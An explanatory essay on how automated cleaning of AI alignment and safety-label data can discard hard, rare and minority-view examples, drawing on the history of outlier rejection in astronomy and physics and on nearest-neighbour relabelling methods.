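# Automated cleaning of alignment data and the loss of hard, rare and minority-view examples

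## What alignment data is and why developers clean it

Alignment data is the set of judgements from which a language model learns what people prefer and what counts as safe. A model trained only to continue text from books and the web does not reliably give helpful answers or refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a burglary. Developers train these behaviours in a later stage, using examples that people or other models have labelled. Some of the labels are wrong, so developers clean the data with programs that search for suspect labels and delete, reverse or down-weight them. Such a program may be unable to distinguish a mistake from a correct label on a difficult, unusual or contested case.

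### Preference pairs, safety labels and reward models

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers and a label that records which answer is better. One pair in the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2022, begins with a user who likes the idea of board games for a date and asks what else the assistant would recommend. One answer suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together, and the other offers to design a board game. The label records which answer a paid rater picked.

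A safety label records whether a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation is harmful. A prompt and its answer may need different labels. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a request for arson techniques, which is harmful, and an answer that explains how fire investigators work, which is safe. The paper's system is a guard model, a separate classifier that learns from safety labels to screen what goes into a chat model or what comes out of it.

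Preference pairs often go into a reward model, which scores answers. The usual formula, which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) set out in *When Human Preferences Flip*, turns the scores *r* of two answers into a probability:

P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model gives A a 73% chance of being the preferred answer. Training adjusts the scores until the labelled winners get high probabilities. Developers then train the chat model to produce answers that score well. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization or DPO, applies the same formula to the chat model itself and needs no separate reward model.) A reversed label swaps the two answers in the formula, so training pushes both scores the wrong way.

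### Where wrong labels come from

Label noise means labels that are wrong by the standard the labelling was meant to apply. Some are simple mistakes, as in the board-game pair, where the rater chose the answer that offered another board game. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), who discuss this pair in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, asked three experienced members of their laboratory to judge 160 pairs from the same dataset. The three could choose one response or say that both were good or both bad. In 25% of the pairs, the majority preferred the answer that the original rater had rejected, and in another 25% it found both answers bad. The researchers traced only 2% of the cases where the three had low agreement to simple mistakes, and 94% to subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds for the same criterion.

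Many of raters' choices are also weakly held. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between answers and then, on 200 occasions, secretly showed them the rejected answer as the one they had picked. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Machine-made labels contain errors too. Correcting a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. According to Wu, the bug was found only through manual inspection months after release.

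Vague instructions are another source. Anthropic chose not to define harm for its raters, hoping for more varied data. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They found that some raters tried to draw out harmful answers with prompts about violent crime and others with a question about alphabet soup, and that the data doesn't mark any difference in severity between the two.

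In other pairs, neither answer is good. Chehbouni and colleagues read roughly 4,200 conversations that raters had preferred as the more harmless of two. They judged 43.7% of them harmful, preferred only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly, which left 11.8% that were acceptable. The comparative label on such a pair may be correct, but it is a mistake to read it as meaning that the preferred answer is safe. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, split these pairs into single conversations with safety labels. By their own estimate, a truly harmful conversation was then as likely to be labelled "harmless" as a truly harmless one, so the labels carried almost no information.

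The overall noise rate depends on what one counts as noise. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, put the usual range for preference labels at 20% to 40%, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives 38.97% for the Helpful and Harmless data. These figures measure disagreement with some reference judgement, so they probably include many honest differences in taste. For safety labels, Zhu and colleagues' program flagged an average of 6.16% across 11 datasets, with a range from about 2% to 15%.

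Test sets also contain wrong labels. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their guard model and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the benchmarks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that most cases in which the guard model's predecessor appeared to miss harm were benchmark mistakes.

### The case for cleaning

In an often-quoted result, Gao and colleagues found that flipping ten more percentage points of preference labels could lower a model's win rate by about thirty points. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the model gave a better answer than it had before training on those labels. To measure the effect, they trained a model with 11 billion parameters, treated its judgments as correct, and used it to label pairs of answers. They then flipped a chosen share of the labels and trained a much smaller model on the result.

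People often quote that figure without mentioning that losses of 20 to 30 points appeared only where more than 40% of the labels were already wrong. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, and even at 45% noise the training still did more good than harm. If typical datasets have 20% to 40% noise, most of them are in the range where added noise causes smaller losses, though some are close to the level where the large losses begin.

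Wu's newer experiments suggest that small amounts of label error do more harm than accuracy shows. Wu flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in the Helpful and Harmless data and trained two reward models of different sizes. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy, the measure developers usually watch, by only 0.9 points. Wu also used the reward models trained on flipped labels to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. With 50% of the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random, but the model's scores for them kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

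Where the errors fall matters as much as how many there are. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward signal nearly vanished. Flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. This is a strong argument for cleaning, but also a reason for caution, because a program has the least evidence about which label is wrong when the scores are close.

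Other measurements are milder. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 0.843 to 0.757 when half of its training labels were arbitrary. Some arbitrary labels are right by chance, so fewer than half were wrong, and Wu found accuracy to be an insensitive measure. In a related field, where models learn reasoning from answers that a program can check, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise. With half the labels wrong, every improved training algorithm it tested still trailed ordinary training on clean data, by 3.1% to 7.3%. That is a reason to fix the data rather than rely on a better algorithm, although many preferences lack the clear right answers that reasoning problems have.

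There is direct evidence that models perform better when trained on cleaned data. Zhu and colleagues trained a small classifier of toxic comments on raw and on cleaned labels, then tested both versions on comments that included labels rechecked by people. Cleaning raised the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 47.3 to 53.9. At a far larger scale, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated by people and models together. The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model ranked first among open models on seven benchmarks, though the quantity of data presumably helped too.

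The obvious alternative is careful labelling by hand. Zhu and colleagues estimate that collecting ten judgements per comment for a dataset of two million comments would cost roughly two million dollars.

### Flagging and treatment

Every cleaner flags some labels as suspect and then treats them, as Yeh and Li (2025) set out in *Clean First, Align Later*, a benchmark of preference-cleaning methods.

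A cleaning program compares each label with the labels of similar examples, the scores of a reward model or the votes of several models, then uses a threshold or voting rule to flag suspect labels. Its removal budget is the share of the dataset it deletes or changes.

Treatment comes in four main forms, and they fail differently.

- **Delete.** If the label was right, the dataset loses a good example.
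- **Flip.** If the label was right, the dataset loses a good example and gains a wrong one. Flipping also does nothing for a pair in which both answers are bad, as Yeh and Li note.
- **Down-weight.** The example stays but counts for less.
- **Send to a person.** This is the most careful option and the most expensive.

Down-weighting can amount to deleting a pair or flipping its label. Xu and colleagues estimate the probability ε that each pair's label has been flipped, and multiply the pair's ordinary training weight by (1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε), where p is the probability that the model currently gives to the label. At ε = 0.5 the weight is zero, which amounts to deletion, and above that it is negative, which amounts to a flip. For a given ε between 0 and 0.5, labels to which the model gives a low probability lose the most weight. With ε at 0.2, a pair keeps 73% of its ordinary weight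 if p is 0.9, but only 38% if p is 0.2. Methods of this general kind can also have trouble with errors that follow a pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a training method designed for noisy labels did worse than plain DPO once 20% or more of the labels had been flipped in a way that favoured short answers.

Developers of current guard models handle disagreement over labels in different ways. *CHILLGuard* (2026) describes a Chinese safety dataset whose final labels come from a majority vote of four language models, so labels are flagged and flipped in one step. The pipeline in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) accepts a label only if three models agree, and passes disputed conversations to human annotators. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives cases with conflicting predictions a separate label, "controversial".

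A false correction is the deletion or flipping of an example whose label was right. False corrections can be common. Human annotators rechecked 1,000 comments whose toxicity labels Zhu and colleagues' program had flagged, and they confirmed an error in 415 and sided with the original label in the other 585. A developer who flipped all the flagged labels would therefore have created more errors than they removed. Flagged comments were still more likely to be mislabeled than unflagged ones, since the annotators found only 189 errors among 1,000 comments that the program had not flagged.

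### Four kinds of example that look alike

What were those 585? At least four kinds of example can disagree with their surroundings, and only one of them is a mistake.

The first is the wrong label, which cleaning is meant to correct. In BeaverTails, a large safety dataset, Zhu and colleagues found an example in which a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books and the assistant replies that there is no legal way to do it. This refusal was labeled unsafe.

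A hard example is correctly labelled, but models tend to get it wrong. For example, a nurse's legitimate question about overdose thresholds uses nearly all the same words as a dangerous one. A harmful request can also look harmless when it is placed inside a short story or a lesson plan. For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected such prompts by choosing those to which an ensemble of classifiers gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. They then asked people to work out what the user really wanted. The new labels matched the old ones for only 72% of the prompts. The new annotators agreed with each other only moderately, so not every mismatch means the old label was wrong. Still, hard examples and wrong labels evidently occur in the same region of the data, and a cleaner has to tell them apart.

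A rare example is a correctly labelled case of a kind that seldom occurs in the data. For example, someone might ask a harmless-sounding question about how toxic a pesticide is and get a sensible answer that, after several paragraphs, turns into instructions for making the poison. The label "unsafe" is right, but the question and most of the answer resemble material labelled safe. In the first training set of Lenin and colleagues, only 3,122 of 144,721 unsafe answers (2.2%) had any safe text before the harmful part. A guard model trained on that data learned to judge the question and ignore the answer. Given a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, it classified both correctly only 13.9% of the time. The shortage came from how the answers were generated, not from cleaning, but it shows what a model fails to learn when such cases are scarce.

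A minority-view example has a label that records a considered judgement most raters do not share. Zhu and colleagues counted an online comment as a threat if more than a tenth of raters saw one. If eight raters in ten read a comment as banter and two recognise it as a phrase used to intimidate people like them, the label "harmful" is correct under that rule, even though similar comments may well be labelled "harmless". The same label would be an error under a majority rule. Whether a minority view counts as noise therefore depends on the developer's chosen standard, and inspecting the example alone cannot settle it.

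All four kinds can produce the same signal, a label that disagrees with the neighbours or the models. The kinds also overlap, since a rare case is often a hard one. Careless changes to borderline labels can do damage. In an early experiment, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. False alarms halved, but the guard model's recall, the share of harmful answers it caught, fell by 17 points because it began treating whole topics as safe. The researchers were deliberately shifting the boundary, not looking for errors, but a cleaner that flipped many borderline labels in one direction could easily have the same effect.

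Any imperfect cleaner will remove some good examples, so the question is whether, at a given removal budget, cleaners delete or flip correct labels on hard, rare and minority-view examples more often than they do other correct labels. The budget has to be fixed because a program that changes 40% of a dataset will affect more examples of every kind than one that changes 5%. Average scores don't help much, because if a kind of case makes up 2% of the data, a model can fail on all of it and lose only two points of overall accuracy. The comparison is also hard to make. Yeh and Li concede that their benchmark cannot measure how often cleaners flag good data, because nobody knows the true labels.

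## The dispute over rejecting outliers in astronomy and physics

Astronomers and surveyors faced a similar problem when they measured the same quantity many times and one reading, an outlier, lay far from the rest. Keeping it could distort the average, but dropping it could discard a good measurement. From 1852 onwards, several of them proposed fixed rules for rejecting outliers, the oldest automatic form of data cleaning. Others criticized the rules for reasons that still apply.

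Rejecting outliers by eye is older still. *The Method of Least Squares and Some Alternatives* (Harter, 1974) describes how Roger Boscovich tried in 1755 to calculate the flattening of the Earth from five surveys. Each of the ten pairs gave a different answer. The average of all ten implied a flattening of 1/255, and leaving out the two most discrepant changed it to 1/195. Neither satisfied Boscovich. The modern value is about 1/298, so dropping the odd results made the estimate worse. In 1778 Daniel Bernoulli questioned the astronomers' habit of discarding some readings and treating all the others as equally good. The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel wrote in 1838 that he had never rejected an observation merely because it lay far from the rest, since only strictly following this rule kept arbitrariness out of the results (Anscombe, 1960, *Rejection of Outliers*).

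### Peirce's and Chauvenet's rules

In 1852, the American mathematician Benjamin Peirce published the first rejection rule based on probability. It compares how probable the errors are if the doubtful readings are kept as ordinary and if they are removed as abnormal. *Peirce's criterion for the elimination of suspect experimental data* (Ross, 2003) quotes the principle that the doubtful readings should be rejected if the first probability is less than the second multiplied by the probability of making exactly that many abnormal observations. The multiplication penalizes removing readings, which would otherwise nearly always look like an improvement.

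William Chauvenet, an American astronomer, offered a simpler test in 1863. Suppose that one of *n* readings lies a distance *d* from the mean. The normal curve, the bell-shaped curve that ordinary measurement errors roughly follow, gives the probability P(*d*) that a good reading would fall at least that far out on either side. Chauvenet's rule rejects the reading if

n × P(d) < 1/2

The left-hand side is the number of good readings one would expect to find that far out. With ten readings, P(*d*) has to be below 0.05, which puts the limit at 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely readings scatter.)

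The rule often rejects good readings from samples that contain no errors. If ten readings are all good and the true mean and spread are known, each has a 5% chance of falling outside the limit, so all ten survive with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. About 40% of such samples therefore lose at least one good reading. In larger samples the figure settles near 39%, because the limit moves outwards but there are more readings that could cross it. Anscombe judged that, very roughly, both rules reject something from an error-free sample as often as not.

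The share of the data that Chauvenet's rule removes depends on how the data is divided. The rule would remove half a reading on average if applied once to 100,000 good readings, but about 5,000 if applied separately to 10,000 batches of ten.

The two rules can also give different results on the same data. Ross gives ten pressure readings, eight between 98.1 and 103.0 and the other two at 89.0 and 90.0. Peirce's rule rejects both low readings, which raises the mean from 98.6 to 100.9. Chauvenet's rejects neither. Ross prefers Peirce's rule because the threshold of one half in Chauvenet's is arbitrary, and Chauvenet himself thought Peirce's the more rigorous. But the readings alone don't show whether the two low values came from a sticking gauge or real drops in pressure.

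Other rules were based on how often observers make mistakes. In 1868 E. J. Stone assumed that each observer makes one gross error in every *m* readings, and called *m* the "modulus of carelessness". According to Cockayne's *Treatment of Outlying Observations* (1962), Stone set the limit so that one good reading in *m* would fall outside it, and argued that this rejected readings at the correct rate. But if an observer errs once in a hundred readings, a rule that removes one in a hundred may still remove the wrong ones. Similarly, a filter that removes a share of a dataset equal to its estimated noise rate may remove the wrong examples.

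### Airy's objection and Edgeworth's answer

George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, rejected Peirce's rule in 1856. Harter quotes him as arguing that probability theory "fails in all questions applying to errors of extreme magnitude", and that the size of an error alone can never justify rejecting an observation. The first point has some force, because observers can check the normal curve near the middle, where they have many readings, but a rejection rule depends on the curve at the edges, where they have very few.

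Joseph Winlock, an American astronomer, published a defence of Peirce the same year. Peirce's son, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, made a more fundamental argument in an 1873 paper. He pointed out that a plain average, which gives every reading equal weight, is the right method only if all the readings are equally precise, which they almost never are. Keeping every reading therefore also rests on an assumption about errors, and often a false one. In 1878, Charles Schott reported favourably on twenty years of using the elder Peirce's rule.

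The economist and statistician Francis Edgeworth thought the two sides were talking about different situations. In *On Discordant Observations* (1887), he argued that the right treatment of an outlier depends on its cause, and he invented small datasets to show how.

Suppose each reading is the sum of ten random digits, and the only possible mistake is to add or subtract 100. In the series 45, 23, 31, 50, 42, 45, 136, the 136 must be a mistake, because the highest possible sum is 90. The 23 is correct, though the odds against so low a sum were about 100 to 1. Airy's approach of removing only obvious blunders by common sense works perfectly here, whereas a probability rule might also reject unlikely but correct readings. Edgeworth conceded that the observer may particularly need such a reading, as in a case Airy had raised.

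Suppose the mistake is recording the sum or difference of two such numbers. A mistaken result can then fall within the normal range. In the series 50, 54, 41, 73, 46, 38, 49, nobody can tell whether the 73 is a mistake. Edgeworth thought a rule like Stone's suited this case, because removing serious errors may be worth losing a few good readings.

In the last case there are no mistakes, but some readings are much less precise than others. Edgeworth averaged varying numbers of random digits, multiplied by ten, and got 31, 45, 43, 100, 43, 47.5 and 100. Each 100 came from a single digit. The plain mean is 58.5, far from the 45 that Edgeworth treated as the true value. A method that gives imprecise readings less weight produced 47.5, but rejecting the two 100s and averaging the rest gives 41.9, which is nearly as close.

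Edgeworth also found that Chauvenet's limit was too tight for small samples, because it assumes that the mean and spread are known exactly, and a few readings can only give estimates of them. In one of Chauvenet's examples, with 15 readings, the published limit was 1.22 and the suspect reading lay 1.40 from the mean. Edgeworth's corrections raised the limit enough to keep the reading, though he admitted that a further correction might lower the limit again.

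Edgeworth also discussed the problem of searching for the worst case. The digit 7 appears unusually seldom in the first 608 digits of π, and the mathematician Augustus De Morgan had implied that this was no accident. The odds against such a shortage are about 45 to 1 for a digit chosen in advance. But someone who checks all ten digits and picks the oddest should expect to find something odd, so Edgeworth reduced the odds to about 5 to 1. A cleaning program that ranks a million labels by how suspicious they look has the same problem on a far larger scale.

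### Newcomb's smaller weights

Simon Newcomb, an astronomer at the US Naval Observatory, examined 684 observations of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun, enough to check whether the normal curve correctly predicted how often large errors occur. According to *Simon Newcomb* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, large errors were more common than the curve allows, and removing some extreme readings did not solve the problem. A mixture of observations of different precision would produce this pattern, so many of the outliers were probably genuine readings made under worse conditions.

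This undermines the calculation behind Chauvenet's rule. If large errors are common among good readings, a limit taken from the normal curve removes far more good readings than the calculation predicts.

In 1886 Newcomb proposed giving discordant readings smaller weights instead of rejecting them. He later criticised rejection rules for being discontinuous. With ten readings, Chauvenet's rule gives full weight to a reading 1.95 standard deviations from the mean and none to one at 1.97, so a trivial change in a measurement can noticeably shift the result. Weights that fall gradually avoid this jump, and some alignment training now treats suspect labels in a similar way. Edgeworth admired Newcomb's method because it started from the harm that errors do. But the method required a guess about how precision varied among the readings, and Edgeworth wondered whether such a loose guess justified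 the extra work.

Later calculations support Newcomb's worry about the plain average. *Robust Estimation*, a survey of such methods, considers data in which 10% of the readings have three times the usual spread. The mean is then about 70% efficient, so it needs roughly 100 readings to match the precision of the best method with 70. A trimmed mean, which leaves out a small fixed share of the most extreme readings, is still about 95% efficient or better. This also favours rejection, because it shows that leaving out extreme readings can improve an estimate even when none of them is a mistake, as long as the aim is to find one central value.

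### Anscombe's insurance policy

The statistician Anscombe thought that earlier writers had misunderstood the purpose of rejection rules. They had treated a rule as a test of whether a particular reading was bad, and argued about how often it should reject. But a chemist who uses a rule every day already knows that bad readings occur and wants protection from them. Anscombe compared this with a householder's fire insurance, which is judged by how much it costs and how much it pays out.

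The premium is the percentage by which the rule increases the variance of the estimate when every reading is good. (Variance is the average squared error, apart from any consistent bias.) The protection is the reduction in the average squared error when some readings are bad. For a large sample with a known spread, Anscombe's approximate formula for the premium is

premium ≈ 2tφ(t) + α

where *t* is the limit in standard deviations, φ(*t*) is the height of the normal curve at that point and α is the share of good readings beyond it. For a premium of 2%, the limit is 3.14 standard deviations, and the rule removes 0.17% of good readings.

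The number of examples that a cleaner deletes can be a poor guide to the damage. Deleting 0.17% of the readings at random would raise the variance by about 0.17%, but the rule raises it nearly twelve times as much because it removes good readings from the edges, where each has the largest effect on the average. For Chauvenet's rule with ten readings, the small-sample version of the formula gives a variance increase of roughly 25%, though the formula is less reliable for so tight a limit. On average, Chauvenet's rule removes about half a good reading, but the estimate becomes as imprecise as if two of the ten had been lost.

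The same policy protects well against gross errors but much less well against moderate ones. With a 2% premium, it catches a reading that is wrong by 5.1 standard deviations about 98% of the time, but one that is wrong by 3.14 only about half the time. Moving the limit to 3.37 standard deviations halves the premium and barely weakens the protection. T. W. Wright recommended that limit in 1884 because it would reject only about one good reading in a thousand.

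Anscombe's rule works poorly for small samples with an unknown spread. With three readings and a 2% premium, it rejects an extreme reading only if that reading lies more than 82 times as far from the middle one as the other extreme does. A bad reading has to be off by 79 standard deviations before the rule has an even chance of rejecting it. Anscombe called the rule "utterly useless and absurd" for practical purposes.

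The calculations assume that one bad reading does not make its neighbours more likely to be bad, and that a reading's chance of being bad does not depend on its correct value. Alignment labels often violate both assumptions. One vague instruction can spoil thousands of similar labels, and raters are more likely to make mistakes on difficult cases.

### A modern defence of rejection

Astronomers still reject outliers because a telescope image contains stray light, cosmic-ray hits and neighbouring stars, and an average that includes them does not measure the brightness of the star of interest. In 2018, Maples, Reichart and colleagues defended an improved version of Chauvenet's rule, called robust Chauvenet rejection. They objected that the original rule uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole sample to test each reading, and outliers distort both.

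Ross's pressure readings show the problem. The two low values raise the standard deviation to 5.02, which puts Chauvenet's limit 9.84 from the mean. The lowest reading is only 9.60 from the mean, so the test rejects neither value, because each outlier makes the other harder to detect. If one instead measures from the median, the middle value, and estimates the spread from the typical distance to it, the spread is about 2.2 and the limit about 4.4. The low readings lie 11.7 and 10.7 from the median, so the test rejects both and keeps the other eight.

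Resistant measures like the median are less precise than the mean when the data are clean. Maples, Reichart and colleagues therefore apply several measures in sequence, starting with the most resistant and moving to more precise ones as they remove the worst outliers. They found that this worked well for many kinds of contamination, even when most of the sample was contaminated. Their method partly addresses Edgeworth's complaint about badly estimated limits, but it relies on the user knowing that the contamination is something other than the object under study.

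### Errors of measurement and differences in the thing measured

That condition comes from a distinction Anscombe drew using the example of a survey of employees' heights. Some of the variation comes from measurement error, such as misreading a ruler. Some comes from what Anscombe called execution error, such as measuring a visitor who does not work there. The rest is inherent variability, since people's heights would differ even if every measurement were perfect.

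An employee's recorded height of 2.1 metres might be an error or might be correct. If it comes from a large error that nobody can correct, Anscombe would discard it and forget it, because the observation failed. If the employee really is that tall, an analyst may still leave the reading out of an average, but has to report it. Leaving out a true extreme value is sometimes wrong, however. Anscombe noted that when most of the variation in a farm's output is inherent, one ought to measure the mean yield, and the median is not an adequate substitute.

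Whether the astronomers' defence of rejection extends to human judgements depends on why a label deviates. A rater who clicks the wrong button makes a measurement error. If a rater misunderstands the task, or does not belong to the group whose views the developer wants, the label reflects execution error. If a rater understands the task, considers a comment and finds it threatening when most others do not, the label reflects inherent variation. Yeh and colleagues traced very little of the low agreement in their review to simple mistakes, and nearly all of it to subjective questions and differing standards. Clearer instructions could settle some of this disagreement, so not all of it has to be inherent variation, but little of it looks like measurement error.

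Deleting minority judgements also does a different kind of harm from deleting good readings. When Anscombe's rule drops good readings from a symmetric curve, the losses on the two sides balance out in the long run, so the estimate becomes less precise, and more readings can make up for that. Minority judgements lie on one side, so deleting them shifts the result. If two raters in ten recognised a comment as a threat and a program deletes their labels as outliers, the measured share falls from 20% to zero, and the answer under the one-tenth rule that Zhu and colleagues used changes from yes to no. Collecting a thousand more ratings and cleaning them in the same way would give the same wrong answer.

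The analogy with physical measurement is much better when a label has one right answer. If someone marks a refusal to help with hacking as unsafe, the mistake is close to misreading a ruler, and deleting the label removes nothing anyone would want to keep.

### Millikan's oil drops

Errors are hardest to distinguish from real variation when an experiment is meant to settle whether that variation exists. Around 1910, Robert Millikan measured the electric charge on tiny oil drops to show that charge comes in whole multiples of a smallest unit. Felix Ehrenhaft, a physicist in Vienna, reported charges smaller than Millikan's unit. An unusually low reading could therefore be a faulty measurement or evidence that Ehrenhaft was right.

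In a 1910 paper, Millikan openly said that he had left out one drop whose charge came out about 30% too low. He was less open in his 1913 paper, which reported 58 drops and described them as all the drops studied over sixty consecutive days. The historian Gerald Holton later read the laboratory notebooks and found many more drops, along with comments praising some results as fit to publish and dismissing others. Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of science, counted 107 drops for the period the published data cover.

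Franklin's recalculation showed that including the omitted drops would hardly have changed Millikan's value for the charge, though leaving them out made the result look more precise. The physicist David Goodstein defended Millikan more strongly, arguing that he had left out incomplete measurements, often for reasons such as trouble with the apparatus. That explains some omissions better than others, since the notebooks show that Millikan had calculated a charge for some of the drops before leaving them out.

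Millikan was right that charge comes in units, but his value for the unit was about 0.6% too low, mainly because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. This shifted the calculated charge on every drop in the same direction, so the results were still consistent with one another, and the error could not have been found with any rule for rejecting outliers.

### The low ozone readings over Antarctica

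The economist William Stanley Jevons warned in 1874 that a discordant result might be true and lead to a great discovery. The usual modern illustration is the ozone hole. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that their ground measurements showed a steep fall in springtime ozone. A NASA satellite also measured ozone over the same region. In the popular story, NASA's software automatically deleted the low readings as impossible, so nobody at NASA saw the hole.

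NASA scientists who worked on the data, among them Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, have given a different account. Because earlier readings had never been so low, the software flagged values below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, but did not delete them. In 1984, while processing data from the previous October, the team noticed a growing number of flagged values over Antarctica. They first suspected the instrument and compared its readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole. The station wrongly reported about 300 units, which suggested that the satellite was at fault. The team still submitted its findings for a conference in August 1985, but the British paper came out first.

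The popular story is right that a program marked true readings as suspect, and that the low values needed extra checking before anyone would believe them. But the team kept the flagged readings and looked at where they fell, and the cluster of flags drew attention to the hole. A trusted second source misled the team because it was wrong. Because the readings had survived, NASA scientists could return to the archive, and in 1986 they published satellite maps confirming the hole and showing that it covered most of the continent.

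## Relabelling by agreement with similar examples

Peirce's and Chauvenet's rules compare each reading with the centre of the sample. Texts have no such centre, so one common kind of cleaning program compares each text's label with the labels on the most similar texts. If a conversation is labelled "harmless" but nine of the ten most similar conversations are labelled "harmful", the program treats the "harmless" label as a probable mistake and may reverse it.

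### How the program works

Docta, the open-source tool that Zhu and colleagues used on their 11 safety datasets, goes through six steps.

1. A ready-made language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists.
2. The program finds the *k* nearest neighbours of each text, meaning the *k* texts with the most similar embeddings. A typical value of *k* is 10.
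3. It counts the neighbours' labels. If two of ten neighbours have the label "harmful" and eight "harmless", the shares are 0.2 and 0.8.
4. It scores the text's own label by dividing that label's share by the square root of the sum of the squared shares. Here "harmful" would score 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.8²), or 0.24, and "harmless" would score 0.97.
5. It ranks all the texts with the same label by score and flags the lowest. The number it flags is its estimate of how many texts with that label have it wrongly.
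6. It gives each flagged text the label that its neighbours favour.

The estimate in step 5 also comes from neighbours, because nobody knows the true labels. The program groups each text with its two nearest neighbours and counts how often each combination of their three labels occurs. It then looks for the error rates that best explain those counts, assuming the three texts always have the same true label.

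With only two labels, the score in step 4 ranks texts in the same order as the share of neighbours with the same label. A simpler version skips the ranking and flags every label that differs from most of the neighbours' labels.

### From Wilson's rule to Docta

The idea goes back at least to Wilson (1972), *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, which considered problems such as reading handwriting and decoding Morse code. A program can classify a new sample by copying the label of the most similar old one, but then a single wrong label is copied to every new sample closest to it. Wilson proposed deleting every old sample whose label differs from those of most of its three nearest neighbours before classifying new ones.

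Suppose that a share *p* of the samples in some region have a particular label. With three neighbours, Wilson's formula for the chance that a sample with this label survives is

s = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

and the label's share of the surviving samples is

p′ = ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − s))

If *p* is 0.2, then *s* is about 0.10, and the label's share of the region falls from 20% to 2.8%. The formula is the same whether the labels are right or wrong.

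Wilson judged the rule by its average error rate, and it does well on that measure. If a fifth of the samples in a region truly belong to the less common class, copying the nearest label is wrong 32% of the time. Editing the data first lowers this to 21.7%, close to the 20% that is the lowest possible without more information. The best possible rule reaches 20% by always choosing the more common class, which misclassifies every member of the other class, and editing gets close to 20% by having nearly the same effect.

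Later versions apply the rule repeatedly, as Tomek (1976) did in *An Experiment with the Edited Nearest-Neighbor Rule*. According to *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018), editing tends to keep examples deep inside their class's region and remove those near its border. Labelling errors are common there, but so are correctly labelled examples that are hard to classify.

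*Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (Bahri, Jiang and Gupta, 2020) adapted Wilson's rule to neural networks. The method trains a preliminary network, usually on the noisy data, and finds each example's neighbours by comparing the numbers the network computes just before its final answer. Examples whose labels don't match their neighbours' are deleted or sent to a person, and a new network is trained on the rest. In tests with deliberately corrupted labels, this often did as well as newer methods or better, and the choice of *k* made little difference. It did worse on photographs when the corruption imitated confusion between similar classes.

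They also proved that, where one label is clearly more probable than the other, and with enough data and a suitable *k*, the neighbours will almost certainly agree with an example's label if and only if it is the more probable label at that point. This helps find errors, but it also means that neighbours will contradict correct labels that are less probable. If 20% of the conversations in a region are truly harmful, the theorem implies that their neighbours will contradict the correct label on every one of them. The guarantee also holds only if the wrong labels are spread out, because wrong labels that lie close together can outvote the right ones.

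*Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) removes the preliminary training, partly out of concern for rare examples. A network trained on noisy labels may memorise common errors more easily than rare correct examples, and then treat the errors as clean. An embedding model that was never trained on the labels cannot memorise their errors. Docta is built on the paper's method, SimiFeat. On photographs that paid workers had labelled, SimiFeat's F1 score for finding wrong labels was 83, against 65 for the best competing method. The gap shrank to about four points when all the methods used the same, stronger embeddings.

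### The assumption that neighbours share a true label

All of these methods assume that an example and its nearest neighbours have the same true label. Zhu, Dong and Liu call this clusterability and measure it as the probability that an example and all *k* of its neighbours share a true class. With embeddings from CLIP, a widely used image model, this was true of 64% of the photographs in a collection with ten classes, but only 20% in a collection with a hundred.

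The method can still work when the assumption fails, because only a majority of the neighbours need to be right. Its F1 score for finding errors was 79 on the hundred-class photographs. But it fails more often on some kinds of examples than on others.

Suppose that *k* is 10 and the program flips a label when at least six neighbours contradict it. Take an example whose label is correct but is shared by only 20% of the region around it, where all the other labels are correct too. Its label survives if at least five of the ten neighbours have the same one. If the neighbours are independent of one another, the binomial formula gives

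P(survival) = Σ C(10, i) × 0.2^i × 0.8^(10 − i), summed from i = 5 to 10, ≈ 0.033

The program keeps such a label about 3 times in 100, but it keeps a correct label shared by the other 80% of the region more than 99 times in 100. In this region, an example with the less common label is therefore about 150 times as likely to be wrongly relabelled as one with the more common label.

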